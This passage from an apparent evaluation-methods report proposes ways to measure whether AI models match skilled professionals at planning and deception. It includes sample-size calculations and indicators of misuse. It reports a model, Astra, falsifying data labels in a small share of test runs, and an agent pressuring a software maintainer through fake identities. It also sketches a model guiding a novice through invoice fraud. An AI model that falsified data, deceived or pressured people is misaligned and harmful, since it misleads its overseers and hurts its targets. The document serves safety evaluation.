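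Rare behaviour takes even more data to detect. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. After *n* runs without a case, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). There were no falsified labels in the 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm of inaccurate data, so the rate in those conditions is probably below 0.015%. It could be much higher elsewhere, and OpenAI warns that a test without failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

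### A decisive test of planning

A convincing test of planning would give models and professionals the same loosely specified project for about six weeks. For example, a regional museum is losing visitors, and its director wants to "do something about it". Each planner gets $5,000 to spend on surveys, small trials or anything else, and can send the director questions. Nobody tells them whether success means more visitors, more income or a better reputation. In the fourth week, the museum loses a grant, so everyone has to revise their plan.

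To test planning, the museum project needs later steps that depend on earlier ones, so a bad survey in the second week should ruin a trial in the fifth. A long project doesn't necessarily have such steps. Peng and colleagues point out that renaming a hundred things is a lot of work, but none of it depends on the rest, while changing how a system stores its data may take fewer steps that each build on the last.

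The project also has to run as a whole, because six separate one-week tests could make a model look much better than it is. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Milestone, a programming benchmark on which agents scored about 80% or higher when they attempted each milestone from a clean starting point. When they had to keep building on their own work, the best score was 38%.

The professionals should be people who do such work for a living. Timing people who are systematically too fast or too slow is a much bigger problem than uncertainty in the human times, which widened the confidence intervals for models' horizons by only 14% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data. Adding more professionals of the wrong kind wouldn't fix that systematic error.

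Everyone would have the same software, information and spending money. One group of professionals would plan without AI, and another would use it however they liked. The model's computing could cost as much as a professional's pay. The model could make several attempts but would have to choose which one to submit, because letting the researchers choose would give it the benefit of their judgement.

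An editor would then put each project's final report and decision log into the same format and style, and three museum experts would grade the project from these. The graders would also guess which projects came from a model. If they guessed right much more than half the time, the grading wasn't blind. The tasks would have to be new and secret, so that no model could have been trained on them.

The margin needs care. Suppose grades run from 0 to 100 and professionals' grades have a standard deviation of 15. A model 10 points below their average would be at about the 25th percentile of professionals, which few people would call parity. A model 5 points below would be at the 37th, which is more defensible. With two professionals per task, the smaller margin takes about 84 different projects:

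(1.645 + 0.84)² × (15² + 15²/2) / 5² ≈ 84

Assigning two people to each of 84 projects for 240 hours apiece would take 40,320 hours of work and cost about $4.8 million at the $119 an hour that *TasteVal* counted for its experts. The 10-point margin would require only 21 projects and $1.2 million. An AI company could easily afford either version, but a university probably couldn't.

### A decisive test of deception

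A test of deception needs targets who know they may be deceived and have reason to care. A study could recruit several hundred people who buy goods or check accounts for a living. Each would meet several "suppliers" by text six times over three weeks and decide whether to renew their contracts. The buyers would keep part of the money they save, and between meetings they could check claims by searching records or calling a reference. They would agree beforehand to take part knowing that some suppliers may lie, and the study would limit what they can lose.

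Half of the suppliers have something to hide, such as a product that is likely to fail. Their instructions give them a financial reason to get the contract renewed but don't suggest a lie. If the instructions supplied the lie, the test would measure only phrasing, which models are already known to be good at.

The human liars should be skilled too. The study could recruit former undercover investigators, professional poker players and actors trained in improvisation, then keep the best performers from a qualifying tournament. Developers would have to provide versions of the models without restrictions on lying. The study should count any remaining refusals separately, because a refusal doesn't show that a model is unable to lie.

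Honest suppliers, both human and AI, are just as necessary. Otherwise a buyer who accused everyone would have a perfect record. They also deal with the problem that people may distrust anything that sounds like a machine, as a hypothetical result shows:

| Supplier | Accused when lying | Accused when honest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Models | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

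Buyers can hardly tell a lying model from an honest one, so the models' lies are harder to detect than the people's, even though buyers accuse the lying models slightly more often than the lying people.

Consistency should be scored separately. Readers who don't know who wrote the messages would count how often a supplier contradicts an earlier statement or a record the buyer could check. They should divide this count by the number of specific claims, because a supplier who says nothing definite can't contradict itself. The last measure is gain, the extra money a lying supplier makes compared with an honest one in the same position. Gain matters because an evasive model might go undetected and stay perfectly consistent but still be bad at deception, losing every contract.

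Comparing the two differences in detection with a margin of 10 points takes about 620 buyer–supplier relationships in each of the four groups, or 2,480 in all, before adjusting for liars who take part several times. At six meetings each, that is 14,880 conversations. The trial by Hackenburg and colleagues had more conversations, so the size is realistic, though the meetings here would be longer and buyers would have to return. A second version by telephone would test whether models depend on being able to write several times as much as a person.

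### What would count as a change in misuse

Criminals could benefit from a model even if it failed both tests, and passing them wouldn't mean that criminals were using it. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success, because cheap attempts can be worthwhile even if most fail. If a model deceives 2% of its targets at $5 per attempt, each success costs $250. A con artist who succeeds 20% of the time at $2,000 per attempt spends $10,000 per success, which is 40 times as much despite a success rate ten times as high.

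Misuse would show that models plan or lie as well as skilled people if the model supplied the plan or the deceit and people without much skill got results that used to take an expert. Cheaper fraud alone would not show this. In the false-invoice fraud, for example, a teenager with no history of crime might ask a model to get money out of a company. The model would pick the accounts clerk, prepare her with small invoices and answer her questions when she became suspicious.

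Investigators would need the conversation with the model, from the developer's records or a seized computer, because the emails alone can't show who thought of the plan. They would also need to know what the teenager could have done without help. An unusually talented teenager or an unusually careless company might explain one such case, but several cases involving unconnected people in different countries using different models would be hard to explain that way.

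The absence of cases becomes informative only slowly, partly because of the misuse lag. Suppose that once a capable open-weight model is available, investigators can be expected to document one such case every three months on average. If the cases occur at random, three months would pass without one about 37% of the time, and a year would pass without one about 2% of the time. If investigators can recognise only a quarter of the cases, they would need four years without one for equally strong evidence.

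A controlled experiment would be faster. Companies could agree to let researchers try to deceive their staff at some point during the year, with no real money at stake. Novices with a model, novices without one and experienced fraud testers would get the same assignment.

### Indicators and who could measure them

| Indicator | Result that would show parity | Result that would show a lasting gap | Who could run it |
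|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: six-week projects with blind grading | Model at most 5 points worse than professionals, with the whole interval inside the margin | Whole interval beyond the margin for several generations of models, with no narrowing | METR or a government institute, with paid professionals |
| Planning: designing evaluations that METR would use | METR staff adopt designs by models as often as designs by outside experts | They regularly adopt the experts' designs and almost never the models' | METR |
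| Deception: six meetings with alert buyers | Models match skilled liars on detection, consistency and gain | Models without refusals keep getting caught, or gain little, in several successive generations | AISI or a university, with access from developers |
| Misuse: documented cases | Unconnected novices get expert results from plans or lies that a model supplied | Years after open release, skilled criminals still do the planning and use models for wording | Police and developers together |
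| Misuse: controlled fraud trial | Novices with a model do as well as experienced testers | Novices with a model do no better than novices alone | AISI or CAISI, with volunteer companies |

A single test can show only that a gap exists at the time of the test. To show that the gap is lasting, researchers would have to repeat the test with new models and find that the gap isn't shrinking. A new generation of models comes out every few months, so even a six-week project is out of date soon after the experts finish grading it.

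The result in the second row would take the least work to obtain, because METR already has the models' results. METR would still need to collect designs from outside researchers and have the same staff grade them without knowing who wrote them. According to Newsroom America's summary, Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests but thought much more work was needed.

Outside evaluators rarely have enough time for the other tests. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR tried the model on a few tasks, one of them open-ended research, but relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Apollo had three days with Astra. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research group Transluce, describes a six-week agreement from November 2026 to review how well OpenAI's own tests capture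 deception and manipulation. Six weeks is long enough for one museum project, but the agreement is to examine existing tests and includes no comparison between models and people.

Universities could avoid the problem of access by testing open-weight models, which they can run for as long as they like and modify to remove refusals. If one of these models matched skilled people, that would settle the question for that model, and the best closed models could very likely do the same. A failure would be little evidence about stronger closed models.

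### Signs that would mislead

When several models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can't distinguish a model that barely matches people from one that is far better, and it doesn't measure performance on harder or vaguer tasks. Epoch AI found an acceleration on checkable tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon on them, but even much faster progress on such tasks wouldn't show how models handle the museum.

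A single incident can prove that a model is able to do something once. The agent that pressured a software maintainer with fake identities showed real planning, but there was no skilled person to compare it with. An incident with a million-dollar loss would get more attention, but it might be weaker evidence of the model's skill if the victim's security was poor.

Testing many models makes a false claim of parity more likely. A model exactly at the edge of the margin has a 5% chance of passing the non-inferiority test by luck. With 12 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Researchers should therefore name the model they expect to pass in advance, or repeat the test with any model that passes.

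Some signs could wrongly suggest that a gap will last. For example, the short horizons inside AI companies that Naam reported may be partly due to impossible tasks. A test that every model fails is also uninformative, because a model that almost passes gets the same zero as one that is nowhere near passing. If the professionals fail too, the task was probably impossible or badly described.
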